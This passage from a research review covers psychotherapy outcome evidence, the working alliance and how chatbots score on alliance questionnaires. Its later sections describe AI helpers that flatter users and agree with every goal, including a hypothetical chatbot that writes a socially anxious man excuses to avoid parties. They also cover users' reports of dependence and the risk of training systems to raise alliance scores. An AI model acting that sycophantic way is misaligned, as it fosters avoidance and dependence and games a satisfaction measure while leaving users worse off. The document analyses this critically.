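Cuijpers and colleagues collected meta-analyses, published from 2010 on, that pooled at least ten direct comparisons between therapies. By their table, 10 of 23 pooled results showed a statistically significant difference. These are some of the results, in standard deviations:

| Therapies compared | Problem | Comparisons | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
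|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT and supportive therapy | Depression | 16 | 0.10 in favour of CBT | −0.06 to 0.25 |
| Nondirective supportive therapy and others | Depression | 30 | 0.20 in favour of the others | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| CBT and others | Eating disorders | 11 | 0.31 in favour of CBT | 0.16 to 0.46 |
| Befriending and others | Psychotic disorders | 11 | 0.37 in favour of the others | 0.13 to 0.60 |
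| EMDR and CBT | Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 11 | 0.43 in favour of EMDR | 0.01 to 0.86 |

The differences for depression are small, which fits the dodo bird verdict fairly well. Supportive therapy and befriending, which offer company and sympathetic listening, did worse than the alternatives in two of these comparisons. Defenders of the verdict can reply that these were not bona fide treatments. That reply doesn't work for the comparison between CBT and EMDR (eye movement desensitization and reprocessing), in which clients recall a trauma while following a moving object with their eyes, because both are bona fide. The evidence that EMDR is better is weak, though, because the confidence interval almost reaches zero and results varied between trials far more than chance would explain.

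Another possible explanation is researcher allegiance, a researcher's belief that one of the therapies is superior. A review of 29 meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and results. That corresponds to a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations, which is larger than any in the table. The mechanism is unclear. Researchers may give their preferred therapy more sessions or better supervision, or they may run weaker trials that are more prone to bias. Wampold and colleagues point out that allegiance usually creates differences between therapies, so the small differences they found are more striking.

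Small trials can create the opposite problem by hiding real differences. Cuijpers and colleagues put the smallest difference that matters to depressed clients at about 0.24 standard deviations, or 1.2 points on the PHQ-9. A trial would need 548 people to detect it reliably. Forty-six trials that compared CBT for depression with another therapy averaged 52 people, enough to detect a difference of 0.79. Therapy's whole benefit over control conditions is probably about 0.5, so the typical trial could not reliably detect even a difference that large. Pooling the trials helps, but only 22% of 289 depression trials had a low risk of bias, too few to reveal small differences on their own.

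Researchers can't prove that therapies work equally well by failing to find a difference. They have to run an equivalence test, which means choosing the largest difference they would regard as unimportant and showing that the true difference is probably smaller. *Psychodynamic treatments taking an embodied perspective and their effect on depressive symptomatology*, published in 2026, applies this test to psychodynamic therapies that attend to clients' experience of their bodies. In four trials with 592 people, the effect of these therapies on depressive symptoms differed from that of CBT by 0.08 standard deviations. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.23, just inside the chosen limit of 0.24. This supports the dodo bird verdict, the claim that different therapies work equally well, better than many inconclusive trials would, although it covers only one kind of therapy and one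 kind of symptom.

Therapies that have similar results at the end of treatment also seem to have similar results later. *Psychotherapy Works*, a 2024 review, describes an analysis of 25 long-term comparisons in which clients of psychodynamic therapies did no better or worse than other clients after treatment ended.

It is reasonable to believe that well-developed therapies for depression have similar average results. This is doubtful for PTSD and eating disorders, and researchers have hardly tested it for some other problems. Wampold and colleagues cite a count of about 250 types of therapy and 300 disorders, which makes far more combinations than trials will ever cover.

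### Whether equal results imply shared causes

Even if the results were exactly equal, Rosenzweig's inference would not follow, because different treatments can reach the same result by different routes. Depression affects people's thoughts, habits and relationships, and these affect one another. A client who learns to question the thought that nobody likes them may start seeing friends again. Another client may start seeing friends first, and then find the thought less convincing. The two would score the same on a depression questionnaire. *Are All Psychotherapies Equivalent?* made the related point in 1986 that "equivalent" can have three quite different meanings.

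Two therapies can also have the same average effect when each works better for different people. One of the trials in Wampold's meta-analysis compared CBT with psychodynamic therapy for depressed people who were looking after a relative. CBT worked better for long-term caregivers, and psychodynamic therapy for those who had started more recently. With the right mix of clients, such a trial would find no average difference, even though it mattered a great deal which therapy each person got.

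Evidence about what changes during therapy hasn't settled the matter. CBT is supposed to work by correcting distorted thinking. A meta-analysis of 26 studies found that clients whose thinking improved also became less depressed, but on most measures CBT did not improve thinking more than other therapies or antidepressants did. All these treatments may work by changing how people think, or distorted thinking may just be another symptom that fades as the depression lifts.

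### Whether techniques add anything

A more direct way to test whether a technique matters is to remove it. In a dismantling study, researchers randomly assign clients either to a full therapy or to the same therapy with one component missing. In an additive study, they add a component to an existing therapy. Wampold and Imel argue that therapies work just as well without their supposedly crucial ingredients, and early evidence supported this. A 2001 meta-analysis of 27 such studies found no significant difference. A later review of 66 studies also found no significant difference in the dismantling studies, but it found a small benefit in the additive studies.

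Cuijpers and colleagues doubt that these studies can support a conclusion either way. In a meta-analysis of 16 such studies of depression, the full treatments did better than versions with a component removed by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all the studies had less than a fifth of the participants they needed to detect an effect of that size, and only one had a low risk of bias. Averaging over different components is also questionable, because if one component in ten is essential and the rest have no effect, the average effect of removing a component will be close to zero.

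Recent studies use component network meta-analysis, in which researchers code each treatment as a bundle of components and estimate each component's effect from the differences between bundles across many trials. *Dismantling Psychological Interventions for Youth with Complex Trauma*, published in October 2026, found that exposure reduced PTSD symptoms by 0.85 standard deviations, though the plausible range ran from 0.06 to 1.60. No single component had a significant effect on depression. Direct comparisons of treatments likewise support the dodo bird verdict more strongly for depression than for PTSD.

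In *Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* (May 2026), goal setting seemed to reduce fatigue, but psychoeducation (teaching clients about their condition) seemed to increase it. If that is correct, a treatment can help on average while one of its parts does harm. A serious weakness of the method is that it usually assumes the effects of components simply add up, and much of its evidence comes from comparing trials that also differ in other ways.

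Similar caution applies to software. In 2026, *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* examined 169 trials of mental health apps. Apps that had users face their fears in imagination had the strongest association with improvement in depression, at 0.76. Without the outlying trials, the figure fell to 0.25 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The case for common factors is no stronger than the case for techniques. Most of the evidence is correlational, such as the link between a therapist's empathy and the client's improvement. To show that a factor causes improvement, researchers would have to establish that it changes before the symptoms do, that more of it brings more improvement, and that nothing else explains the link. They would also need experiments that manipulate the factor and a theory of how it works. Cuijpers and colleagues conclude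 that no factor, common or specific, has met all these requirements. Common factors are especially hard to test because they are built into treatment, so researchers can't measure a factor like therapist empathy in a control group on a waiting list.

### Lambert's pie chart

In 1992, the psychologist Michael Lambert published a pie chart that attributes 40% of clients' improvement to factors outside therapy, 30% to common factors, 15% to expectation or placebo effects, and 15% to specific techniques. He based these numbers on his impressions of the literature, not on any calculation, but the chart has led many clinicians to believe that researchers have measured the contribution of common factors.

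Cuijpers and other colleagues later tried to calculate the shares of improvement from trials of supportive counselling. They attributed the improvement in control groups (33%) to factors outside therapy and placebo effects, the extra improvement under counselling (50%) to common factors, and any further improvement under other therapies (17%) to specific techniques. This result seems to vindicate Lambert.

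Cuijpers and colleagues warn against using these figures. The gap between counselling and the other therapies depended heavily on which therapy the researchers favoured, and most of the trials had a considerable risk of bias. The calculation also treats counselling as consisting only of common factors, a view Laska and colleagues reject, and assumes that the effects of different causes can be added up. If clients find an explanation convincing only because it comes with a technique they can try, there is no correct way to divide the credit between the explanation and the technique.

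### Whether any warm helper will do

*The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* (Fiorentino Polipo, Springinsfeld and colleagues, 2026) reviews a few studies that bear directly on whether anyone who supplies the common factors can replace a therapist. In the best known, the Vanderbilt I study, Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley had college students with general interpersonal difficulties see either highly experienced therapists or professors with no training in therapy. Strupp and Hadley had picked the professors for their warmth and told them to use whatever forms of conversation they thought would help. After three to four months of sessions twice a week, both groups of students had improved more than the control groups, and did not differ significantly from each other. A later study of group therapy had the same result.

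In a more recent study, Anderson and colleagues recruited 23 doctoral students as helpers. Eleven were training in clinical psychology, and twelve were in fields such as biology. Clients did better with helpers who had scored high on interpersonal skills, whatever the helpers were studying.

These results count against the view that training is what makes therapy work. They also count slightly against the contextual model, since the professors had no set procedure and no shared theory of what was wrong with the students, though they may well have offered explanations and advice of their own. But the studies were too small to detect modest differences, and the clinical students in the last one were only two years into their programme. The clients came from university samples, so the results may not hold for people with severe problems. The helpers were also all human, and were often chosen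 for being good with people.

### What carries over to AI helpers

*Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* (2025), a perspective article by an independent researcher in Athens, uses the dodo bird verdict to argue for AI therapy. It presents common factors as proven and as the main reason no therapy is superior to the rest. On this view, developers can make AI therapy more effective by building in empathy, positive expectations and shared goals.

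This may be good design advice, but the evidence for it is thin. No common factor has passed the causal tests, and one of the larger studies that the article cites suggests the opposite. Michael Ewbank and colleagues used deep learning to analyse large numbers of online CBT sessions. They found that clients had higher odds of improving when more session time went to cognitive and behavioural techniques, and that too much talk unrelated to treatment seemed to hinder improvement, though these findings are also only correlations.

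In *Waiting for a digital therapist*, Grodniewicz and Hohol criticise what they call the "efficacy overflow argument", which they find implicit in the marketing of mental health chatbots. The argument is that a chatbot is evidence-based because it follows the principles of a therapy that has evidence behind it. This doesn't follow, because the evidence comes from trained therapists who saw clients over many sessions. The argument from common factors has the same gap, except that it appeals to warmth and hope instead of the principles of CBT.

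Grodniewicz and Hohol also ask how developers can build an AI therapist when psychologists disagree about what makes therapy work. Developers have to decide which kind of therapy to train a system on and what to count as success. The two philosophers don't think these problems are insoluble. One solution they suggest is for software to make up for the lack of a therapeutic relationship by delivering techniques more skilfully and consistently than people do. They note that some writing exercises relieve distress without any such relationship. If this approach works, chatbots could succeed even though the common-factors argument for them is wrong.

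The dodo bird verdict covers only "bona fide" treatments, and the definition of that term is narrow. Every treatment in Wampold's meta-analysis involved a therapist with at least a master's degree, so no AI helper could have qualified. If we waive that condition and count software as a therapist, a chatbot built around a CBT manual might meet the rest, provided it adapts to the user and doesn't just play back a script. A general assistant adapts readily, but usually follows no manual or defined therapy. A companion app that offers only affection, with no explanation of the user's problem and no procedure for dealing with it, would fail Laska's requirements as well as Wampold's. Its closest human counterparts are probably befriending and supportive counselling, which tended to do somewhat worse than structured therapies.

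Another reason the verdict doesn't extend to untested helpers is that therapies go through a selection process before they enter comparative trials. By then, someone has usually designed the therapy, written it down, taught it to therapists and found some sign that it works. Treatments that do nothing or do harm mostly drop out before that point, which is part of why established therapies have similar results. A new AI model has not been through that selection, so its developer can't use those results as evidence that the model works.

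The verdict does suggest that a developer with two carefully built chatbots for depression, one based on CBT and the other on interpersonal therapy, could sensibly expect similar average results until a trial shows otherwise. AI helpers could also make the old dispute easier to settle. Cuijpers and colleagues mention an experiment in which some therapists strengthen their relationship with clients while others keep it steady, but they consider it ethically difficult. With software, researchers could hold the techniques fixed, vary only the warmth, and recruit the 548 people that a therapy trial almost never reaches. They would still have to justify giving distressed people a version that they expect to be worse.

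## The working alliance, with a therapist and with a machine

The working alliance, one of the most studied common factors, is the bond between client and helper together with their agreement on goals and tasks. Clients who report a good alliance tend to have better outcomes, and people who use chatbots often report one within days. Developers have cited these ratings in support of their products, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the questionnaire measures and why a good alliance goes with better outcomes.

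### What the alliance is and how researchers score it

The psychologist Edward Bordin gave the working alliance its standard definition in the 1970s, with three components. Client and therapist agree on goals, such as being able to travel by bus again. They agree on tasks for reaching those goals, such as a short bus ride every day. They also have a bond of trust and respect. Bordin expected different therapies to need different mixtures of the three.

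The alliance is broader than empathy or liking. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, point out that an observer can identify a single remark as empathic, but the alliance emerges from how two people work together and can't be found in any one remark. A client can also like a therapist who understands them well and still not know what the sessions are for.

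The alliance is harder to separate from satisfaction. Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, cite a correlation of 0.67 between alliance scores and a scale of satisfaction with parent training, which means the two measures share about 45% of their variance.

Most researchers now use some version of the Working Alliance Inventory. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe how the short form works. Clients rate 12 statements, four each for bond, goal and task, from 1 ("seldom") to 5 ("always"). The statements cover, for example, whether the therapist likes the client (bond), whether the two agree on what is important to work on (goal), and whether they are working on the problem in the right way (task). The score for each component is the average of its four items.

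Suppose a client's ratings are 5, 4, 5 and 4 for bond, 3, 3, 4 and 2 for goals, and 2, 2, 3 and 2 for tasks. The component scores are 4.5, 3.0 and 2.25, and the total is 3.25. This client trusts the therapist but doubts the treatment, but you can't see that from the total alone.

The score records the client's view, and therapists are poor judges of that view. Li and colleagues compared counsellors' and clients' ratings of 728 text-based sessions on a Chinese counselling platform. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.30 for goals and tasks and 0.22 for the bond. Scores also depend on the questionnaire. Flückiger and colleagues pooled studies that used 39 different questionnaires, and the four most common share less than half of their variance.

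### How strongly the alliance predicts outcome

Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 independent samples of adults in face-to-face therapy, with about 30,000 clients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278, so alliance accounted for about 8% of the variance in outcomes. A client whose alliance rating is one standard deviation above average can expect an outcome 0.28 standard deviations better than average, or 1.4 points on the PHQ-9 if its standard deviation is 5. If both measures follow a bell curve, 59% of clients with above-average alliances will also have above-average outcomes.

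The finding is very stable. Earlier meta-analyses, going back to 1991, found correlations between 0.21 and 0.29, and the 2018 one showed no sign of publication bias. The correlation did not differ significantly by type of therapy, but it was weaker, at about 0.15, for people with eating disorders or substance use problems.

The correlation between alliance and outcome was almost the same as in face-to-face therapy, 0.275, in 23 samples of people who had therapy by internet, email, video or phone. That estimate is less certain because it comes from only 1,178 clients. These treatments generally involved a human therapist or guide, so they don't show how much an alliance with a program matters.

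The 8% for the alliance and the therapist effect of about 5% overlap, so comparing them does not show that the relationship matters more than the therapist. The therapist effect covers every way in which therapists' results differ, including their skill at building alliances. The 8% also includes differences between clients of the same therapist.

### The therapist's part and the client's part

The correlation between alliance and outcome could arise in two ways. Some therapists may build good alliances with most of their clients and get better results because of it. Alternatively, some clients may get on well with almost anyone and also recover more easily. Only the first explanation would give a service a reason to train its therapists to build alliances.

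Researchers can separate the two by splitting each client's rating into the average rating for that therapist and the client's difference from it, as Baldwin, Wampold and Imel did in 2007. Flückiger and colleagues cite that study and a later meta-analysis as evidence that therapists account for a considerable part of the correlation.

Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, tested the idea less directly across 152 studies. They divided the number of clients in each study by the number of therapists. When one therapist treats every client, all the variation in alliance comes from the clients, but when many therapists each treat a few, more of it can come from the therapists. The ratio helped predict how strongly alliance correlated with outcome, even after the team adjusted for who rated the alliance, the questionnaire,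 the study design and whether clients had personality disorders. Studies with many therapists may differ in other ways, so this is only indirect evidence that the therapist's part matters.

In a study of one chatbot, as in a study of one therapist, only the users differ. If alliance correlates with improvement in such a study, users who felt more of a bond did better, perhaps because they were more hopeful to begin with.

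### Whether a good alliance causes improvement

Clients who are already feeling better may rate the alliance more highly, so the alliance could predict the outcome without affecting it. In the 2018 meta-analysis, the correlation with outcome was 0.22 for alliance ratings from the first five sessions and 0.30 for ratings from near the end. This difference fits that explanation, but two measurements taken close together usually correlate more strongly anyway.

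Some studies adjust the correlation between alliance and outcome for how ill clients were at the start and how much they had already improved. In 66 studies that reported results with and without such adjustments, the correlation fell only from 0.25 to 0.22. So initial severity and early improvement, at least as far as the researchers measured them, probably explain little of the correlation.

A sharper test follows the same client from session to session. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, obtained data on 5,350 clients from 17 studies in nine countries and analysed the first seven sessions. They expressed each score as a departure from the client's own average, in units of that client's own standard deviation. Clients who are always cheerful, or who rate everything highly, therefore can't produce the result.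 In simplified form, the model is:

$$S_{t+1} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_t + \beta_2 S_t + u + e$$

Here *S* is the client's symptoms, *A* is the alliance and *t* is the session. *u* and *e* are the remaining differences between clients and between sessions. The model controls for current symptoms, so β₁ estimates whether a better-than-usual alliance predicts lower symptoms at the next session.

A better-than-usual alliance predicted lower symptoms at the next session (β₁ = −0.065). A second model tested the opposite direction and found that higher-than-usual symptoms predicted a worse alliance, with a coefficient of −0.148. This does not mean that symptoms have twice as much influence, because the two effects were measured over different intervals. Clients usually reported their symptoms just before a session and the alliance just after it, so the effect of symptoms on alliance had to last about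 50 minutes, and the effect of alliance on symptoms about a week.

Both effects are small. In the Leeds data described earlier, clients' PHQ-9 scores varied from session to session with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so a session with an alliance one standard deviation better than usual would lower the next score by about a quarter of a point. The benefit could build up over many sessions, since lower symptoms in turn predict a better alliance. But the alliance's effect on symptoms was weaker for clients with more severe symptoms, at roughly −0.04 for those one standard deviation above the average severity and −0.09 for those one standard deviation below it. People with severe symptoms, who should be the main concern of a safety evaluation, therefore seem to gain the least from a good session.

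Even this design can't rule out other causes. A promotion at work could make a client both happier with the therapist on Monday and less depressed a week later. The same person also filled in both questionnaires. Cuijpers concludes in Metapsy's *Is the therapeutic alliance the most important part of therapy?* that the evidence is still too weak to call the alliance a cause of improvement. That is fair, but the session data make it unlikely that the alliance is only a by-product of feeling better, and they best fit a small effect of each on the other.

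### Alliance scores for chatbots

The largest study of alliance with a chatbot, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues' *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (2021), examined Woebot, an app that delivered CBT in conversations of five to ten minutes. The app gave new users the inventory, with "Woebot" in place of "therapist". Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, did the same for a rival app, which used AI to interpret what people typed but replied with text its staff had written.

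Later studies surveyed people who had used a system for longer. Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026), in *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, questioned people with cancer after four weeks with a relaxation app in which a scripted character named Lumy coached them. The table shows these scores beside those that clients gave the human counsellors in the study by Li and colleagues.

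| Helper | Who gave the ratings | When | Bond | Goals | Tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | 36,070 users | Within 5 days | 3.84 | 3.25 | 2.99 | 3.36 |
| Wysa | 1,205 users with symptoms of anxiety or depression | Within 5 days | 3.98 | 3.62 | 3.33 | 3.64 |
| Lumy | 117 people with cancer | Week 4 | 4.04 | 3.46 | 2.79 | 3.43 |
| Human counsellors, by text | 82 clients, 793 sessions | After each session | 4.07 | 3.89 | 3.65 | 3.87 |

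The chatbots come close to the human counsellors on the bond but fall well short on goals and tasks, with a gap of 0.3 to 0.9 points on tasks. The people and settings differ too much for an exact comparison, but all three apps show the same pattern. The pattern is easy to miss because Darcy and colleagues and Beatty and colleagues both based their comparison with human therapy on the bond. Woebot's users gave an average of 4.20 to the statement that they and Woebot respected each other, but only 2.53 to the statement that the sessions had made it clearer to them how they might change.

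Systems built on large language models also get good alliance scores. According to Psychiatric News (2025), users of Therabot formed an alliance within four weeks comparable to that of people in outpatient psychotherapy. Therabot users spent about six hours with it on average and sent 260 messages. The trial had 106 participants, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). The average alliance score was about 3.6, which *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* calls moderate. The trial's control group was a waiting list, so the comparison with psychotherapy relies on scores from other studies.

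Mostovoy and colleagues report the highest scores, for Pat, an AI agent that helps parents deal with difficult behaviour in their children. The average was 4.10 at weeks 4 and 8 and 4.04 at week 12. But the parents also attended live groups with human therapists, which may have raised their opinion of Pat. Also, only 20 parents gave ratings at week 12.

These studies probably overstate the strength of the typical user's alliance. Only 20% of eligible Woebot users completed the questionnaires in time, and the Wysa sample was 1.8% of the people invited (though some of the others had too few symptoms to qualify). People who disliked the app had little reason to answer. The chatbots also asked the questions themselves, and users may feel rude telling a friendly character that they doubt it likes them. Both papers had authors who worked for the app's developer.

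Darcy and colleagues also compared ratings from the first five days with ratings that studies of human therapy collected after two to eight weeks. The early ratings are at least as likely to reflect a good first impression as to show that software forms bonds faster than people do. When Beatty and colleagues asked again three days later, the average rose from 3.64 to 3.75, which was not a significant change, and only 226 people answered.

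### What the questionnaire measures when the helper is a program

Several items make sense only if the helper has feelings. Users gave an average of 3.89 to the statement that Woebot liked them, although the app's scripts included reminders that it was not a person. They may have believed it, played along, or taken the statement to mean that the app was pleasant. *A bridge, not a destination* raises the possibility that such scores reflect qualities that users project onto a system. The answers were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.89), but users can answer consistently without meaning what a therapist's client would mean.

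People can complete the inventory even when there is no relationship to rate. *Motive-Oriented, Personalized, Internet-Based Interventions for Depression* describes an experiment in which participants saw extracts from an online programme that mentioned a contact person. They then filled in the inventory about this person, whom they had never interacted with.

The goal and task items cause a different problem. *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot* treats these items as less relevant to its chatbot, Fido, because users decided on goals and tasks as they went along, so it also reports the bond score separately. Schläpfer and colleagues worded the bond items to refer to Lumy and the goal and task items to refer to the app as a whole. In their study, a high bond score and a low task score may simply mean that people liked Lumy more than the exercises.

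One can reply that even between humans, the inventory measures the client's impression of the relationship, not whether it is mutual. The counsellors in China mostly failed to guess their clients' impressions. If a client's impression of a program predicts recovery as well as an impression of a therapist does, it may not matter much whether the relationship is mutual.

### Whether the scores predict outcome

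Schläpfer and colleagues tested this with Lumy by comparing alliance at week 4 with distress at week 10, adjusting for initial distress, sex, age and how much people had expected the app to help. A better alliance went with less distress, with a correlation of −0.18. This accounts for about 3% of the variance and is close to the figures for early alliance with human therapists. But the confidence interval runs from −0.35 to 0.00, and the analysis excluded 160 of the 277 participants because they had not supplied enough follow-up data.

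Agreement on goals and tasks predicted lower distress, with correlations of −0.19 and −0.20, but the bond did not clearly predict it (−0.10, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.09). The difference between the components is small and uncertain, and many users gave the bond the highest possible score, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, Schläpfer and colleagues cite other studies of digital treatments with the same pattern. If this pattern holds, chatbots score best on the bond, which is the weakest predictor of whether they help.

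The study doesn't rule out reverse causation either. Users who had already improved by week 4 may have rated the app more highly and stayed better until week 10.

*Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion from much weaker evidence, Reddit posts about using AI for mental health. The researchers coded whether each post described a strong bond, agreement on goals and agreement on tasks, and whether its author felt positively about the AI. They measured how strongly each element was associated with positive feeling using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.93 for tasks, 0.79 for goals and only 0.12 for the bond. The first two figures are suspiciously high, probably because someone who writes that a chatbot's exercises suited them has already expressed a positive feeling about it. The low figure for the bond is more informative. Some people described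 a strong bond but were unhappy about it, and many of them wrote of addiction or emotional dependence.

A good alliance can form without a clear benefit. In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety to a CBT assistant, a psychodynamic assistant or a waiting list. Both assistants ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In weekly ratings, the alliance formed early and remained stable for the four weeks, so anyone judging the assistants by alliance alone would have called them successful in the first week. At the end of treatment, though, neither group was significantly less anxious than the waiting list. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit at that point, because each group had only about 34 people. A month later, the psychodynamic group was significantly less anxious than the waiting list, by 0.65 standard deviations.

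### Empathy and the helper's standing

Ratings of empathy have a similar weakness. They show how a chatbot's words come across, but not whether the user and the chatbot have agreed on anything or whether the user will be better off in a month. *Blocking the Reflection* nevertheless cites evidence that people find language-model chatbots highly empathic in medical settings as support for the claim that chatbots help through a strong alliance.

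The effect of a helper's words may also depend on who seems to be behind them. Herbener and Damholdt (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy*, argue that therapists help partly by being human and being recognised professionals. On this view, an AI can match a therapist's wording and still have less effect. Transcripts would not show this difference. Herbener and Damholdt cite research finding that even trained therapists can't reliably tell AI and human transcripts apart.

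The framework's "genuineness gap" concerns the therapist's humanity. Suppose a client confesses something shameful and expects disgust. If the therapist responds with acceptance, the client may conclude that they are more likeable than they thought. This inference depends on the client believing that the therapist could have felt disgust but did not. A program's acceptance does not provide this evidence, because the client knows that nobody formed an opinion of them. The framework therefore predicts that kind words will do less good when people know a machine wrote them.

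Clients arrive with beliefs about whether a helper can help them, and these beliefs affect how much they hope for and whether they do the exercises. Software has a credibility gap because it lacks the licence and office that encourage confidence in a therapist, so clients need some other reason to trust it. This part of the argument resembles the contextual model, in which expectation is one of the routes to improvement.

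The framework is mainly theoretical. Herbener and Damholdt cite one study in which a chatbot's empathic behaviour tended to make it seem less authentic, and another in which people found a chatbot's support less helpful if they did not implicitly credit it with a mind. They acknowledge that people vary a lot in how far they see a mind in a machine. Woebot's scores suggest that many users will rate a self-declared robot as caring, but the theory is about whether seeing it that way helps them. To find out, researchers would have to give all participants the same replies, tell only some participants that a machine wrote the replies, and follow everyone's symptoms.

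The lack of a human may also have advantages. Hlynsson and colleagues note that people may disclose more to an AI because they know it can't judge them. For someone with social anxiety, this could make it easier to start treatment. But it could also let them avoid being open with a person who might disapprove, which is what they most need to practise.

### The helper that agrees with everything

Suppose a man with social anxiety asks a chatbot to help him get out of a party. The chatbot says he is right to protect his energy, writes him an excuse and praises him for setting boundaries. He rates the bond a 5 because he feels understood, goals a 5 because the chatbot supports his goal of feeling less anxious, and tasks a 5 because the excuse is just what he asked for. His anxiety falls that evening. But he does the same thing every week, and after six months he hardly leaves the house.

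A therapist would probably have suggested that he go to the party for half an hour. He might have disliked the idea and rated tasks a 2, in which case the chatbot would score higher on the inventory.

The inventory allows this because it measures whether the two parties agree, not whether what they agree on is wise. This matters less in human therapy, where a client who agrees with the therapist has usually agreed to something sensible, because therapists have training, a treatment in mind and colleagues who may question their decisions. The correlation of 0.28 comes from relationships of that sort, so we can infer little from it about a helper that will accept any goal the user proposes.

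Defenders of the alliance can object that the chatbot and the man never had one. Flückiger and colleagues state that agreement doesn't mean automatically accepting the client's goals, and that a strong alliance often results from negotiation. In their example, from the fifth session of a course of CBT, a client with an anxiety disorder says that the therapist is the expert and should tell him what to do. The therapist thanks him for his trust but says they need a shared understanding. The client then calls his thought diary, where he was supposed to record situations and thoughts, silly and hard work. The therapist asks what is silly about it and keeps to the subject. The client turns out to be afraid of what an honest look at himself might reveal, and unsure whether to discuss the diary with his wife. A helper that did only what pleased him would have dropped the diary and learned neither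 of these things.

This is a good defence of Bordin's concept but not of the questionnaire, since a client can give the same ratings to negotiated agreement and to flattery. Researchers have developed a separate questionnaire to measure negotiation, which *The Alliance Negotiation Scale* tests on Portuguese psychologists.

Disagreement also matters because repairing the relationship afterwards can itself help the client. Therapists call a breakdown in the alliance a "rupture", as when a client feels criticised and withdraws. Flückiger and colleagues (2020) report that ruptures are common and that outcomes tend to be worse if they go unresolved. A client who expects every quarrel to end a relationship can learn that this one didn't, but a helper that always gives way offers no chance to learn this. High alliance scores can also conceal ruptures, because clients who see themselves as too friendly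 may report a strong alliance and not mention what went wrong.

There is little direct evidence on how often AI helpers cause harm by agreeing too readily. The Reddit posts about dependence come closest, but the people who wrote them chose to post, and nobody measured their symptoms. Such harm is somewhat plausible, since *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* suggests that chatbots may appeal to users partly because they tend to affirm users' feelings and behaviour.

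Some evaluations of AI now look beyond the user's impression. *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark for mental health conversations, scores how well a model maintains the alliance on a scale from 1 to 6. A model gets a 1 if it ignores signs of a rupture, dismisses feedback or fosters dependency. To get a 6, it has to notice ruptures, repair them with empathy and guard against dependency. An agreeable chatbot could therefore lose marks even if its user was delighted. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) treats the alliance as one of three parts of the quality of care, along with the patient's progress and how faithfully the AI delivers the intended therapy. Assessing all three would reveal poor progress even when the alliance score was high.

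Alliance scores would be a poor measure of safety even if helpers never flattered their clients. If alliance and outcome follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.28, more than a quarter of the clients with the worst 5% of outcomes will report an above-average alliance. A service that looked for harm only among its dissatisfied clients would miss all of these clients. The scores would become an even worse measure if developers trained their systems to raise them, because agreeing with users is probably easier than helping them.

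The best argument for caring about the alliance anyway is that it keeps people in treatment. Flückiger and colleagues had dropout data for 11 of the 17 datasets in their 2020 paper, and clients with better early alliances were less likely to drop out, with a correlation of about 0.24. The correlation in the 2018 meta-analysis was 0.18. Dropout is a serious problem for mental health apps, so a chatbot that people like could do more good than a slightly more effective one that they abandon after a day.

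This argument depends on the treatment being worth staying in. A course of therapy ends, and a therapist who is doing no good may notice and refer the client to someone else, but a general assistant or companion app has no set end. A strong bond means users get more of its advice, whether good or bad. If the advice is bad, the bond gives it more time to do damage and may keep users away from friends or therapists who would disagree.

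## How often therapy clients get worse, and with whom

Some clients finish therapy with worse symptoms than they had at the start. Published estimates of this share range from about 1% to 10%, mainly because researchers have counted different things. These figures don't measure how many clients therapy harms, because some of these people would have got worse anyway.

### Worse, harmed, or no better

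Reliable deterioration is a worsening in a client's score, whatever the cause. Therapy has harmed a client if they are worse off than they would have been without it, but nobody can observe how the same person would have done without therapy.

A client who gets worse during therapy hasn't necessarily been harmed by it, and one who improves may have been. Suppose a man starts therapy with a PHQ-9 score of 12, loses his job in the second month and ends at 19. He has deteriorated, but without his therapist he might have reached 23. Now suppose a woman starts at 18 and ends at 16 after spending six months going over old grievances with her therapist, when on her own she would have recovered to 8. Therapy harmed her, but a service that looks only for rising scores would miss it because her score fell.

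Side effects are a separate matter because they can occur in a treatment that is working. Exposure therapy, for example, makes many clients more anxious for a while. *Safety of psychological interventions for adult post-traumatic stress disorder* (Hoppen, Lindemann and Morina, 2022) cites a study in which 93% of people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder reported at least one adverse event. It also cites research suggesting that clients whose symptoms flare up early in exposure therapy do no worse in the end. Metapsy's *Can psychotherapy have negative effects?* lists other complaints, such as new symptoms, brooding about the therapy, stigma and strain on the family. Researchers have not agreed on which of these count as negative effects, so it is unclear how common they are.

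*Unsuccessful Psychotherapies* (Oasi and Werbart, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which about one client in five dropped out, meaning they stopped therapy earlier than they had planned with their therapist. It also describes a study of adolescents, some of whom dropped out because they were dissatisfied, some because they had got what they needed, and some because their lives were too unstable for regular sessions. A high dropout rate can therefore be a warning sign, but it doesn't show that clients were harmed.

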